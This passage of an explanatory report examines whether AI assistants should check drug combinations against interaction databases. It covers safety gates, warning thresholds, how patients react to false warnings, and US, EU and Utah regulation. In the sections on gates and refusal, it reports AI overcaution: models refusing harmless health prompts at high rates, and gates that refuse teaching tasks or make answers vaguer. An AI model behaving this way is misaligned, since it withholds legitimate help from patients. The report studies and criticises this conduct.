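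The examples in MDIA's table of dangerous situations pair a drug with a condition, not with another drug. One example is loperamide, a diarrhoea medicine, for someone with a fever. The gate applies if, for example, a doctor asks the system to translate a leaflet that recommends loperamide to a patient with a fever.

TietAI applied the gate only to writing tasks whose output a patient might follow, such as discharge instructions. According to the paper, the gate added 2.2 points out of 100 across all 525 tasks, and 5.0 points on the tasks designed to cause errors. In an earlier version, the gate covered every type of task, and the score on a sample of 50 tasks dropped by 13.8 points. The drop came from the refusals described earlier, of teaching and similar tasks that merely named a drug.

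Neither number is precise. The paper reports a sampling error of about 2 points for the full set, which is as large as the gate's gain, and about 7 points for 50 tasks. In the same paper, another change seemed to add 3.4 points on 50 tasks but then lost 2.5 on all 525. The broad gate could therefore have lowered the score by much less than 13.8 points. There is better evidence that it did lower the score, since the paper traces the drop to a specific kind of refusal.

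Benchmarks can also miss this drawback, depending on what they reward. *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety gate for assistants that talk to patients. A small model classifies the question and can ask about missing facts such as age or pregnancy. GPT-4o mini then writes a reply under instructions based on the result. Two checks score the reply for clinical risk and unsupported claims, and the system releases it only if both scores are low. The process takes about 14 seconds. The paper reports that the system beats GPT-4o mini alone on three tests of safety and factual reliability.

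In its opening example, a woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. GPT-4o mini alone tells her to consult her healthcare provider. It adds that doctors may recommend aspirin for women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure, but that regular use is otherwise not advised. The gated reply says that aspirin is "sometimes used in specific circumstances", that it can carry risks, and that she should ask her midwife or obstetrician. Nasarian and colleagues rate the original reply as high-risk and the replacement as safe.

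Their reason is that the original reply offers guidance without establishing whether she has the condition that would justify it. But the system could have asked her, and the original already referred her to a professional. If her doctor had prescribed aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, she would learn from the original that this is a recognised use, while the vaguer reply might worry her into stopping. Neither score rewards a reply for being informative, so a gate tuned to them will tend to shift replies towards referral.

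*MedRule-KG* (2025) is closer to a test of routing. It compares three conditions in which a model judges whether a drug combination is unsafe. In the first, the model has only a plain description of each drug. In the second, it also gets structured facts, for example that one drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down the other, and rules for applying them. In the third, a simple program checks the model's verdict and replaces it if it conflicts with the rules. These conditions roughly match model judgment alone, forced lookup and a hard gate.

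The program guarantees only that the verdict follows the rules, which may themselves be wrong. If the same rules also supply the answer key, the gate scores 100% even if they describe real patients badly. The gate also corrects only a yes-or-no verdict. A chat reply also contains an explanation, which can be wrong even when the verdict is correct, as the warfarin example from *DART* shows.

### Training a model to use the patient's details

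A deeper problem with fixed rules is that the same drug can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *MedGuardBench* gives the example of ibuprofen, which is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who has damaged kidneys or takes warfarin. The paper concludes that medication safety checks need to be based on the individual patient rather than a fixed rule.

The ibuprofen and warfarin half of that example works against the conclusion, because interaction checkers contain rules about such pairs. The rules that the paper rejects use only the new prescription, while a checker also uses the patient's other medicines. The argument is much stronger for kidney function, age, allergies and pregnancy, which most interaction rules don't cover.

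To test the idea, the researchers built 5,001 scenarios about 87 common medicines. Each has a patient profile with 20 fields, a proposed prescription, and labels for 17 kinds of risk. Claude wrote the scenarios from each drug's Drugs.com and DrugBank pages and was told to use only documented risks. About half of the safe scenarios were meant to look risky, so that a model couldn't succeed by treating every illness as a danger. Five medical students reviewed about a tenth of the set.

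In the main experiment, the researchers trained six models with the patient's profile and the same six without it, then tested both versions on drugs that hadn't appeared in the training. The models with the profile were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate, and the share of safe prescriptions they wrongly flagged was 12 to 40 points lower. The models without it also caught most of the dangers, but largely by flagging nearly everything that might be dangerous.

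The gap may be somewhat inflated. Both versions learned from explanations that cite the patient's details, so the versions without a profile had to imitate reasoning about facts they couldn't see. The paper acknowledges that better-matched training could close part of the gap. The answer key also inherits any omissions in Drugs.com and DrugBank. Although the benchmark is used to argue against fixed rules, its correct answers come from these databases, and it tests whether a model can apply their warnings to a particular person.

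One of its side experiments is relevant to forced lookup. After basic training, Qwen3-4B wrongly flagged 24.6% of safe prescriptions. The rate fell to 17.1% when the researchers trained the model to write out a check of each risk before its verdict. It was almost unchanged, at 24.9%, when they put the check in the prompt instead. The prompt contained a checking procedure, not a database record, so a lookup result might have more effect. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that putting the right material in the prompt will make a model reason better.

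The trained models did much worse outside the benchmark. The researchers built further tests from real hospital, survey and side-effect records, using rules to label each case as safe or unsafe. The models flagged 71% to 98% of the cases labeled safe. The researchers treat these rates as upper bounds because the labels are rough. They suggest that the models had learned from simple invented patients to associate a detailed history with danger.

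Another test resembles the typical chat question, in which someone names only two drugs. It used 750 pairs from DDInter, the open academic database, and described the same healthy patient for every pair. The catch rates given here are calculated from the paper's false-alarm rate and its average of sensitivity and specificity. Before training, Qwen3-4B caught about 54% of the interacting pairs and raised false alarms on 45% of the others. After basic training, it caught only about 1% of the interacting pairs and raised almost no false alarms. The best of the trained models caught about 73% and raised false alarms on 47%.

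A lookup in DDInter would have found every one of these pairs, but DDInter supplied the answers, so this comparison can't fairly measure a checker's accuracy. The result does show that training a small model to weigh a patient's circumstances can leave it unable to identify interactions that are easy to look up in a table. This supports using a checker to find interactions and a model to assess whether they matter for a particular patient.

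### Comparisons with pharmacists and older software

The 2025 study of 91 prescribing errors, drawn from 40 invented cases in 16 medical specialties, also compared pharmacists working alone, a model with retrieval working alone, and the two together. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* reports that pharmacists with the model did best, with an accuracy of 61%. On errors that could cause serious harm, they were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists alone.

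The study presents the model as an alternative to rule-based alerts, but none of the three arrangements used them. A pharmacist with an ordinary interaction checker might have improved as much. The best result depended on a professional who could reject the model's bad suggestions, and the pair still missed about four in ten errors. The model-only arrangement is closest to someone asking a chat assistant at home, except that experts had already written out the study's cases.

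*Improving Drug–Drug Interaction Detection in Surgical Inpatients* (Sivakumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested Katana AI, a language model built for healthcare, on the medication charts of 39 surgical patients who took 293 medicines between them. Katana identified 125 interactions, of which 117 (93.6%) were accurate according to the BNF. Pharmacists were accurate 85.9% of the time, and ChatGPT did substantially worse. Katana took an average of 32 seconds per patient, while the pharmacists took almost four minutes.

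The 93.6% is a positive predictive value, so it doesn't measure how many interactions Katana missed. Katana also differs from ChatGPT in both its model and its drug information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. To show that the drug information made the difference, the researchers would have needed to test Katana without it.

Some research examines what a model adds to a database. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes a system for the last check before a pharmacy hands over a prescription, in which a language model must verify each point against a pharmaceutical knowledge base. The system's F1 score was 13.4% higher than that of traditional rule-based software. This fits the other evidence that rules alone perform poorly, and it is a reason to prefer a forced lookup, where the model can still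 interpret the result, over a gate that only repeats the record.

A model with access to good sources can still misuse them. OpenEvidence is an AI search tool for clinicians, and the company claims that almost two-thirds of US doctors use it. In UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), the pharmacist Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues report that it recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medicine and answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarising research that didn't apply. Neither mistake concerned a drug combination, and two examples can't establish an error rate. But the second is a familiar kind of retrieval failure, in which the source is genuine but doesn't fit the question. Bergsbaken advises clinicians to use such tools alongside other resources, which is easier for a doctor than for a patient.

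### The experiment that is missing

The proposal to route drug combination questions through a checker assumes that a language model gives better answers when it must query a licensed interaction database, such as Lexicomp or Micromedex, than the same model does without one. No published study appears to have tested this. Database suppliers and AI companies have the means to test it and may have done so privately.

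The experiment wouldn't be hard to set up. Researchers would ask one current model the same questions from memory, with optional lookup, with forced lookup and behind a hard gate. The questions should come from the public and keep their misspellings, brand names and missing details, because a list of generic names wouldn't test the steps where routing is most likely to fail.

The answer key couldn't come from the database being tested, so a panel of pharmacists and doctors would have to judge each combination independently. They would also have to judge the whole reply, since a correct warning can come with harmful advice, such as stopping an essential medicine.

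The mix of harmless and dangerous combinations should match real use, and only the companies that hold the conversations can supply that proportion.

Sample size is another obstacle, though a modest one. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the model alone catches 85% of dangerous combinations and adding a checker raises this to 92.5%. A study that gave each design a separate set of questions would need about 275 dangerous combinations per design for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need fewer if both designs answered the same questions. Henry and colleagues had 59 lists with an interaction, and Bang and colleagues had 50 dangerous pairs.

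## Which questions should trigger the check, and what should the user be told?

Whichever database an assistant uses, its operator has to decide how likely a danger must be before the assistant warns about it. Warning about every possible danger can also be unsafe, because people act on false warnings too.

### When a warning is worth giving

Let p be the chance that a combination is dangerous for the person asking, H the cost of missing a real danger, and C the cost of a false warning. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × H, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. A warning is worth giving when silence would cost more:

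p × H > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C ÷ (C + H)

If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false warning, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. If it is only five times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%.

In the earlier example of 1,000 combinations, a flagged combination had about an 8% chance of being dangerous. That justifies a warning at the 2% threshold but not at the 17% one. If only 5 in 1,000 combinations that people ask a chatbot about are dangerous, the chance falls to about 2.2%, just above the lower threshold.

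One threshold can't suit every drug pair, because the harm from a missed interaction and the harm from a false warning both vary. Taking an opioid with a benzodiazepine can stop someone's breathing, while many listed interactions cause only mild side effects. The harm from a false warning varies at least as much. Wrongly skipping an optional painkiller prolongs a headache, but wrongly stopping a heart medicine could put someone in hospital. If that outcome is worse than the interaction itself, the threshold rises above 50%.

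The wording of a warning also affects C. A small chance of danger justifies "Keep taking both and ask your pharmacist this week", because that warning does little harm if the combination turns out to be safe, but "Do not take these together" requires a much larger chance. An assistant therefore needs a separate threshold for each strength of warning.

The formula assumes that a correct warning always prevents the harm. If only half of users follow the warning, the 2% threshold rises to about 4% (1 ÷ 26). Nobody appears to have measured C or H for chat users, so any ratio is a judgment. If the operator writes the ratio down, a pharmacist can at least dispute it.

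### What false warnings do to people

Research on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, tends to treat false alarms as a minor problem. For example, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes their main downside as extra use of health services. Interaction warnings are different because people can respond to them on their own by not taking a medicine.

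The clearest evidence comes from HIV. Antiretroviral drugs work only if people take them consistently, but many people believe that alcohol makes these drugs toxic. In *Alcohol-antiretroviral interactive toxicity beliefs as a potential barrier to HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis*, Kalichman and Eaton (2017) surveyed 272 HIV-negative men in Atlanta who might have used the drugs to prevent infection, and 75% held at least one such belief. *Unhealthy Alcohol Use in People Living with HIV* cites another study by Kalichman and colleagues, in which up to 80% of drinkers with HIV skipped doses to avoid a supposed interaction.

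Clinic advice sometimes contributes to missed treatment. In *‘We have goals but [it is difficult]’*, South African women with HIV said some clinic staff told them not to take their medicine on days when they drank, while others told them to take it and wait several hours before drinking. The women ended up missing treatment at weekends, when they drank most.

*Prevalence, beliefs and impact of drug-drug interactions*, a survey of people with HIV in Spain, found that the belief that mixing drugs is toxic accounted for about 23% of the variation in missed treatment when other factors were held constant. Actually having a potential interaction accounted for about 2%. The survey can't establish cause, since people who already skip doses may adopt the belief to justify skipping them.

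Package leaflets can have a similar effect. In *Patient information leaflets*, participants in five of the six focus groups said they had stopped a medicine after reading its leaflet. Some changed the dose without asking their doctor. Many others asked a doctor, pharmacist or relative for help, which is what a warning should prompt. Focus groups can't show how common each reaction is.

The best data on lay users of a checker come from Sweden. Justad, Askfors and colleagues (2021), in *Patients’ Use and Perceptions of a Drug-Drug Interaction Database*, surveyed 406 private users of Janusmed, a database for health professionals that anyone can register to use. If they found an interaction, 93.1% would talk to the prescriber, but 11.3% would consider adjusting the treatment themselves and 8.1% would consider stopping the drug. (They could choose more than one answer.)

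The true rates among chat users are probably higher. Only 12.6% of those invited completed the survey, some respondents were medical or pharmacy students or retired health professionals, and people often say they would act more sensibly than they do. One respondent said they would normally ask the clinic first but might lower the dose or pause treatment if the clinic was hard to reach. Most health conversations with ChatGPT take place when clinics are closed. Of the respondents, 83.7% used Janusmed to check medicines a doctor had prescribed, so a false warning would often concern a drug they need.

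Warnings can also worry people without changing what they do. *Current Knowledge about Providing Drug–Drug Interaction Services for Patients* (Hammar, Hamqvist and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which learning about an interaction made participants feel more at risk but didn't lead them to adjust their doses. The review found no studies of what happens to patients who use interaction checkers, so it offers no evidence on whether false alarms lead lay users to ignore later warnings. Doctors' experience suggests they might, but 64.4% of the Janusmed respondents checked only a few times a year and would have had little chance to tire of alerts.

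### Sorting the requests

People who mention two drugs don't all need the same thing. A sensible system would sort their questions before deciding what to do with a lookup:

| Type of request | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| A planned combination | "Can I take Advil with warfarin?" | Ask what else the person takes, then check every pair |
| Substances already taken | "I took both and now I feel faint" | Give emergency or poison-centre advice before any lookup |
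| A change to prescribed treatment | "Can I skip warfarin this week so I can take Advil?" | Advise against changing it alone and refer to the prescriber |
| A general question | "Why does grapefruit affect some statins?" | Explain, and check only if the person names drugs they take |
| A clinician's query | "Which anticoagulants suit a patient on carbamazepine?" | Show the full records, with the evidence grades and dates |

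For planned combinations, the assistant should ask about alcohol, herbal products, supplements and non-prescription medicines by name. Asking only about "any other medicines" is probably not enough. *Self-Medication Safety Behaviours and Recognition of Pharmacological Risks* warns that advice to "check for interactions" may not make people think of these products.

Requests to change treatment are probably common. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026), a British patient-safety specialist reports that some patients now ask chatbots to critique their medication plans. A checker is poorly suited to such requests because its records describe the effects of taking two drugs together, not of stopping one. For instance, carbamazepine speeds up the breakdown of many other drugs, so if a patient stops taking it, the levels of those drugs can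 rise even though their doses stay the same.

General questions mostly need no gate, and adding one can reduce performance, as MDIA's score did when its gate covered every type of task. But someone who asks which common medicines are dangerous together may be a worried parent or may be considering suicide. *Between Help and Harm* found that models often gave neutral or even instructional answers to indirect questions of this kind, although they could label the same messages as signs of a crisis. An operator could have software act on that label so that the reply offers crisis support even when the model would have left it out.

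An assistant usually can't verify that someone is a clinician. Account types can also be misleading, even when users are honest. All 522 respondents to the Janusmed survey had accounts registered as "Patient" or "Other", but Justad and colleagues excluded 106 of them because they used the database for work. When a user claims to be a doctor, the assistant can reasonably provide more detail, but it should keep the warning.

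### When the person has already taken them

Someone who has taken two substances and feels faint needs to know whether they are in danger now. Sam Nelson's question about blurred vision was of this kind. The danger depends on how much the person took, when they took it, their age and their symptoms, none of which an interaction record covers. A "moderate" rating or an empty result could also persuade them to wait. If a person has collapsed, is having a seizure, is struggling to breathe or can't be woken, the assistant should first tell the user to call an ambulance.

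If the person has no such symptoms but may have taken something harmful, a poison centre is a better source than a database because its specialists can ask follow-up questions and assess the whole situation. In the US, poison centres answer calls at all hours on 1-800-222-1222.

The rules of an existing automated service support this order. National Capital Poison Center's *About webPOISONCONTROL* describes a free online tool that toxicologists built from more than 3,000 sets of rules, each for one ingredient. Users enter the substance, amount, symptoms and time since exposure, as well as the person's age and weight. The tool then recommends staying at home, going to an emergency department or phoning a poison centre. However, it tells people who took more than one substance to phone instead. It also excludes cases involving self-harm or pregnancy, babies under six months and people over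 79. An operator with only an interaction database should also leave combinations to a human, since toxicologists with a purpose-built tool do so.

Sending people to a phone line does lead to some unnecessary calls, though. Chary, Reid and Litovitz (2026), in *How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree*, entered 800 low-risk cases from one poison centre into two online tools, webPOISONCONTROL and PoisonHelp. The centre's specialists had kept 93% of the people at home, while webPOISONCONTROL would have kept 62% at home and PoisonHelp 17%. Both tools referred nearly everyone else to the phone line rather than to a hospital. Chary and colleagues are connected with webPOISONCONTROL, and they excluded cases that involved several substances.

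Handling poisonings without a poison centre may cost much more. *A Survey of Primary Care Offices* (Austin, Brooks and colleagues, 2012) asked 100 American practices how they would handle typical poisoning calls if no centre existed. They would have sent 82.5% of the calls to 911 or an emergency department. There is less evidence that poison centres improve patients' health. *Management of pharmaceutical and recreational drug poisoning*, a guideline for doctors, recommends consulting one in severe or complex cases but found no conclusive study of the benefit.

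The emergency advice should be fixed text that software displays, because models still misjudge urgency. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Newer models did better on breathing problems in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. Of 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash underestimated 8, and Grok 4.1 underestimated 11. The two tests used different cases, so they don't measure how much models have improved, but even 4 in 50 is a high rate when the mistake could be fatal.

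### Three ways to use a result

For the other requests, the operator has to decide how much authority to give the database's result. The database could set a minimum warning, which the model may strengthen but not weaken. The model could be allowed to disagree as long as it shows the database's rating. Or the assistant could withhold its answer and refer the person to a professional.

Two pairs from Shareef and colleagues' comparison of databases show the difference. Doctors often prescribe the cholesterol drug atorvastatin to people who take the anticoagulant dabigatran, and only one of the three databases, Micromedex, advises against the combination. All three advise against taking carbamazepine with rivaroxaban, another anticoagulant. Carbamazepine can lower the level of rivaroxaban so far that it no longer prevents clots.

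| Use of the result | Atorvastatin with dabigatran | Carbamazepine with rivaroxaban |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum warning | "Avoid" with Micromedex, which the model can't soften; no required warning with Lexicomp | "Avoid" with any of the three databases, even if the user objects |
| Visible disagreement | The model can explain that it considers the risk small, but must show Micromedex's rating | The model could wrongly play down the danger, but the user would still see the rating |
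| Answer withheld | "Ask a pharmacist or doctor" | "Ask a pharmacist or doctor" |

A minimum warning works well for carbamazepine with rivaroxaban, because the databases agree and a user can't persuade the assistant to drop the warning. For atorvastatin with dabigatran, it could impose one publisher's unusual opinion on many people. It also doesn't stop the model from warning excessively, as GPT-5 did in the intensive-care test, because the model can add to the minimum.

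Showing the user the disagreement suits the atorvastatin pair better. The model could explain that the databases differ and that the prescriber has probably considered both drugs. But a user with no training then has to choose between a database and a fluent explanation, and may believe whichever lets them do what they already wanted.

If the assistant withholds its answer, both users get the same message, so the person on carbamazepine cannot tell that their question is more urgent and might wait months for their next appointment.

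An operator could combine approaches by setting minimum warnings for a short list of drug pairs that several databases and a panel of pharmacists classify as dangerous, allowing visible disagreement about the rest, and withholding a verdict when it can't identify a drug.

Even for a pair on the short list, the word "avoid" is not enough. The required text has to specify the action as well as the severity, and the right action depends on whether the user already takes both drugs. Someone who already takes carbamazepine and rivaroxaban could have a seizure if they suddenly stop the first, or a stroke if they stop the second. The minimum warning should therefore tell them to contact the prescriber or a pharmacist the same day and to keep taking both until they have done so. Someone who hasn't started the second drug should speak to a professional before the first dose.

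### Wording the result

Many people don't know what a drug interaction is. Hammar and colleagues describe a study of leaflets in which participants didn't understand the term, despite having good computer skills and relatively high education. Some could find the interaction in the leaflet without understanding what it meant. In the Janusmed survey, 93.3% said the texts were easy to understand, but those users had sought out a professional database, and nobody tested their understanding.

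A reply should name the two substances, describe what could happen and which symptoms to watch for, and explain what to do, including which substance to leave out in the meantime. One Janusmed respondent would skip an over-the-counter drug that interacted with a prescribed one, but phone the doctor about two prescribed drugs. That is a reasonable default for an assistant, because the user keeps taking the medicine that is usually more harmful to miss.

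Empty results need more care, because the right wording depends on the cause:

| What happened | What the reply could say |
|---|---|
| The database rates the pair as having no known interaction | "This database lists no known interaction between these two drugs, as of today." |
| The database covers both drugs but has no record for the pair | "This database has no record for this pair. That doesn't mean they are safe together." |
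| The software didn't recognise a name | "I couldn't identify one of these, so I haven't checked it. What ingredients are on the label?" |
| The lookup failed | "The check didn't work, so I have no result for this pair." |

The reply should also mention what the database leaves out. Janusmed's public database mainly covers interactions that change drug levels in the blood. Most additive effects, where two drugs cause the same effect, are in a separate database that only health professionals can use, so a member of the public who checks two drugs that both cause drowsiness could get an empty result even though the relevant information exists. In that case, the model could add its own warning about drowsiness.

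Consumer apps have missed even more interactions. Hammar and colleagues describe a test in which 23 apps identified only about 60% of 26 known interactions. If the illustrative checker's sensitivity were 60%, it would miss 8 of the 20 dangerous combinations, and about 1% of the combinations it didn't flag would be dangerous. That is below the 2% threshold, so the assistant wouldn't need to warn about every empty result, but it still shouldn't call an unflagged combination safe.

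### Refusing too much

Operators worried about these errors may be tempted to refuse more questions. In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often 30 models refuse harmless health prompts that resemble harmful ones. They collected 2,306 harmful prompts, had a language model rewrite them as harmless ones, and kept the 31,920 rewrites that at least four of seven moderation models classified as not harmful.

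On the hardest set of about 1,000, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Opus 4.1 50.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 46.9% and Qwen-Max 0.1%. In the drug abuse category, the closest to questions about recreational drugs, the rates were 60.0%, 53.3%, 29.3% and 1.3%, respectively.

These rates don't measure how often models refuse everyday questions. The hardest set contains only prompts that at least 10 of the 30 models refused, so its average refusal rate is at least a third by design. Some prompts are also strange. One asks for a way to reframe the colours in skin images to support an "illusory melanocytic story", which a cautious doctor might decline too. The researchers also counted refusals by searching for keywords, so the counts could include replies that declined one part of a request and answered the rest.

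A low refusal rate doesn't make a model safe, either. Qwen-Max gave a partial or full answer to about 70% of the hardest prompts, but it was worse than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models at rejecting the harmful originals. Refusal rates also depend on the test. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that a model can look well balanced on one benchmark and refuse too much on another, partly because some models react to individual words. One of its harmless test questions is "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Words such as "overdose" or "mixing" might trigger similar refusals of questions about medicines.

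*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) shows how a deterministic gate can add to the problem. In its gate for mental-health chatbots, a language model answers questions about each conversation, and software then applies rules that two trainee clinical psychologists helped write. One rule bars replies from giving a dose or instructions for taking a named medicine but allows general education about it.

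Lyu and colleagues tested the gate on replies to 500 of Zhang and colleagues' prompts. After they revised the rules and the questions, the share of replies it blocked rose from 6.0% to 16.0%. Only 56 replies passed unchanged. Another 364 passed with an added line that referred the user to a professional. In 359 of those, the software added the line because the model couldn't determine how distressed or impaired the user was and the software assumed the worst. If unknown facts had triggered no rule, the software would have blocked 24 replies instead of 80. The researchers have no evidence on whether assuming the worst catches crises that ignoring unknown facts would miss.

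The same choice arises with an interaction gate, because most people don't mention their kidney function, how much they drink or everything else they take. If the software assumed the worst about each of these, nearly every combination would trigger a warning. Asking the user about one or two of them would often resolve the uncertainty with less harm than refusing to answer or giving a needless warning.

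## What do regulators and courts require?

No American, EU or British rule appears to require a general chat assistant to check drug combinations against a database. American law does require pharmacists to screen Medicaid patients' prescriptions for interactions before dispensing them. Adding an interaction check to an assistant could legally make part of it a medical device, and could help or hurt the operator if a user sues.

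### Software for clinicians and software for patients

In the US, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions, and FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), explains the four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information such as patient records and clinical guidelines. It must also support a health professional's decisions and let that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

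An ordinary interaction checker for doctors can meet all four. One of the FDA's examples is a program in which a clinician enters several drug names and gets back the known interactions. The FDA adds in a footnote that such alerts should link directly to a trusted, current source, such as the labels on DailyMed.

Software for patients can't qualify, because the last two conditions refer only to health professionals. The FDA states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. It doesn't give a separate reason, but its discussion of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much, suggests that patients are less able to question a recommendation. Most people with a headache can't read the evidence behind a "Major" rating for ibuprofen with warfarin and disagree with it, as a pharmacist can.

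The FDA chooses not to regulate many of these devices, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. According to the FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*, the agency doesn't expect their makers to apply for review before release or to register the software. The FDA's examples include interaction checkers for the public, both for drugs and for herbs taken with drugs. But under its broader policy on device software, the FDA still regulates software that analyses a particular patient's details and recommends treatment to a lay user.

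| What the software gives a member of the public | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| A searchable copy of a medical reference book | Not a device |
| General patient education | Not a device |
| A report on interactions among the person's medicines, using their age, sex and diagnosis | Possibly a device, but the FDA doesn't enforce the rules |
| A summary of reported interactions between a herb and a drug | Possibly a device, but the FDA doesn't enforce the rules |
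| A treatment recommendation based on analysis of that person | A device that the FDA regulates |

### Would a checker make the assistant a device?

The argument that adding an interaction checker would make a chat assistant a medical device rests on intended use. The FDA doesn't treat a phone as a medical device merely because it can run medical apps, provided the phone's maker doesn't market it for that purpose. A general assistant can claim similar treatment. But an operator that licenses a drug database, routes drug questions through it and advertises the result has created evidence of a medical purpose. The FDA assesses products with several functions one function at a time, so the checker could be a medical device without making the assistant's unrelated functions, such as suggesting recipes, into one.

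A hard gate is more exposed to regulation than a forced lookup, because telling a user to "avoid this combination" is closer to a directive than reporting an interaction is. The 2026 guidance tolerates software that gives clinicians a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but that concession doesn't extend to software for patients.

The opposing argument starts from the FDA's list, which includes interaction information for patients and allows the software to use the person's diagnosis and current medicines. An assistant that tells someone on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen is making a patient-specific recommendation whether its answer came from a database or from its training, so leaving out the checker doesn't obviously help. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that OpenAI can't keep ChatGPT Health outside FDA oversight just by saying it isn't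 for diagnosis.

Using a checker might even make an assistant for clinicians less likely to count as a medical device, because a database record with its sources gives a doctor much more to review than a model's unsupported answer does.

The second argument fits the American texts better. A checker alone is among the legally safer health functions an operator could add, and the regulatory risk comes mainly from personalised treatment advice, which assistants already give without a checker. But the protection is limited, because the FDA can change its enforcement policy and its list describes software that produces "a report", not a language model that rewrites the report as conversation. The two entries on interactions also don't mention alcohol or illegal drugs, although the FDA describes the list as incomplete.

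The policy could also discourage good advice. Someone already taking carbamazepine and rivaroxaban should be told to contact the prescriber today and to keep taking both drugs until then. Telling them to contact the prescriber carries little legal risk, because the FDA's list includes software that advises people when to consult a professional. But the advice to keep taking both drugs could count as a treatment suggestion, even though it leaves the prescribed treatment unchanged. A cautious lawyer might delete that advice, and some users would then stop taking their anticoagulant. The FDA could settle whether it counts by publishing an example.

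FDA has started to reconsider the rules for generative AI. On 18 August 2026, it released a discussion paper with 26 questions (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*), and comments closed on 19 October. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. According to a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, tests designed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices, which can produce too many different outputs to test. An interaction checker does have bounded inputs and fixed outputs, so a regulator could test its records one by one, but would still need another way to assess the reply that the model writes around them.

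### The EU and the UK

EU law also depends on the maker's intended purpose, but it is stricter. In 2017, in a case brought by Philips and the French trade association Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice held that a software function that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses is a medical device. The software was for doctors, so the EU has no direct equivalent of the American exemption for clinicians' interaction checkers.

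The court was interpreting an older directive, but the current Medical Device Regulation defines devices in similar terms. Its Rule 11 generally puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. These rules may not cover a general assistant that answers from its training alone and whose operator disclaims any medical purpose, but if the operator adds a check of the user's own medicines, they probably cover that function. The EU rules therefore discourage adding such a check more than the American rules do.

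The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties such as risk management and human oversight for AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties for AI in regulated products until August 2028. A plain lookup table may not count as AI under the Act, but the language model that explains its results does.

Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 derive from the directive that the court interpreted in 2017, so a check that uses a patient's data is probably a device there too. Much decision-support software falls into the lowest risk class, in which the maker declares its own compliance, so an operator faces a lower barrier than in the EU. However, the British regulator, the MHRA, has proposed moving more software into higher classes, and an operator can't rely on a published promise like the FDA's.

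### Utah requires a check, but not a database

Utah has made interaction screening a condition of letting an AI system renew prescriptions. The company Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement with the state in October 2025, which can be extended once by up to a year. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically forbid such a service, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

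The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed despite its title, allows Doctronic's AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days but not to start or change a treatment. It excludes controlled drugs. Before each renewal, the system must review all the patient's medicines and supplements for harmful interactions. If it detects a potential interaction, it must pass the case to a doctor, according to Medical Economics (2026).

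Doctors also have to evaluate the interaction screening. They review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes out, and every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it goes out. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company samples 10% of cases. The state can amend the terms in writing, which may explain the difference.

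This is the closest official precedent for a forced lookup, but the agreement doesn't name an interaction database, set a minimum sensitivity, or specify how severe an interaction must be to count. Rivaroxaban and diclofenac are both on the list of drugs Doctronic may renew, and databases rate the severity of their interaction differently. Whether a doctor sees such a case could depend on the database Doctronic uses, or on a language model's judgment if it doesn't use one.

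The screening also depends on a complete medication list. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a prescription network, to confirm details of the drug it is renewing, but patients may have to report supplements and non-prescription painkillers themselves. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' health records. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare reports that the board wanted the pilot suspended immediately.

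Utah's agreement with Doctronic covers only prescription renewals, so someone who asks Doctronic's free health chat about two drugs doesn't get the required screening. The state waived professional discipline but not liability, so a patient harmed by a missed interaction can still sue. Utah has a second agreement, with Legion Health, according to Drug Topics (2026).

### What the lawsuits claim

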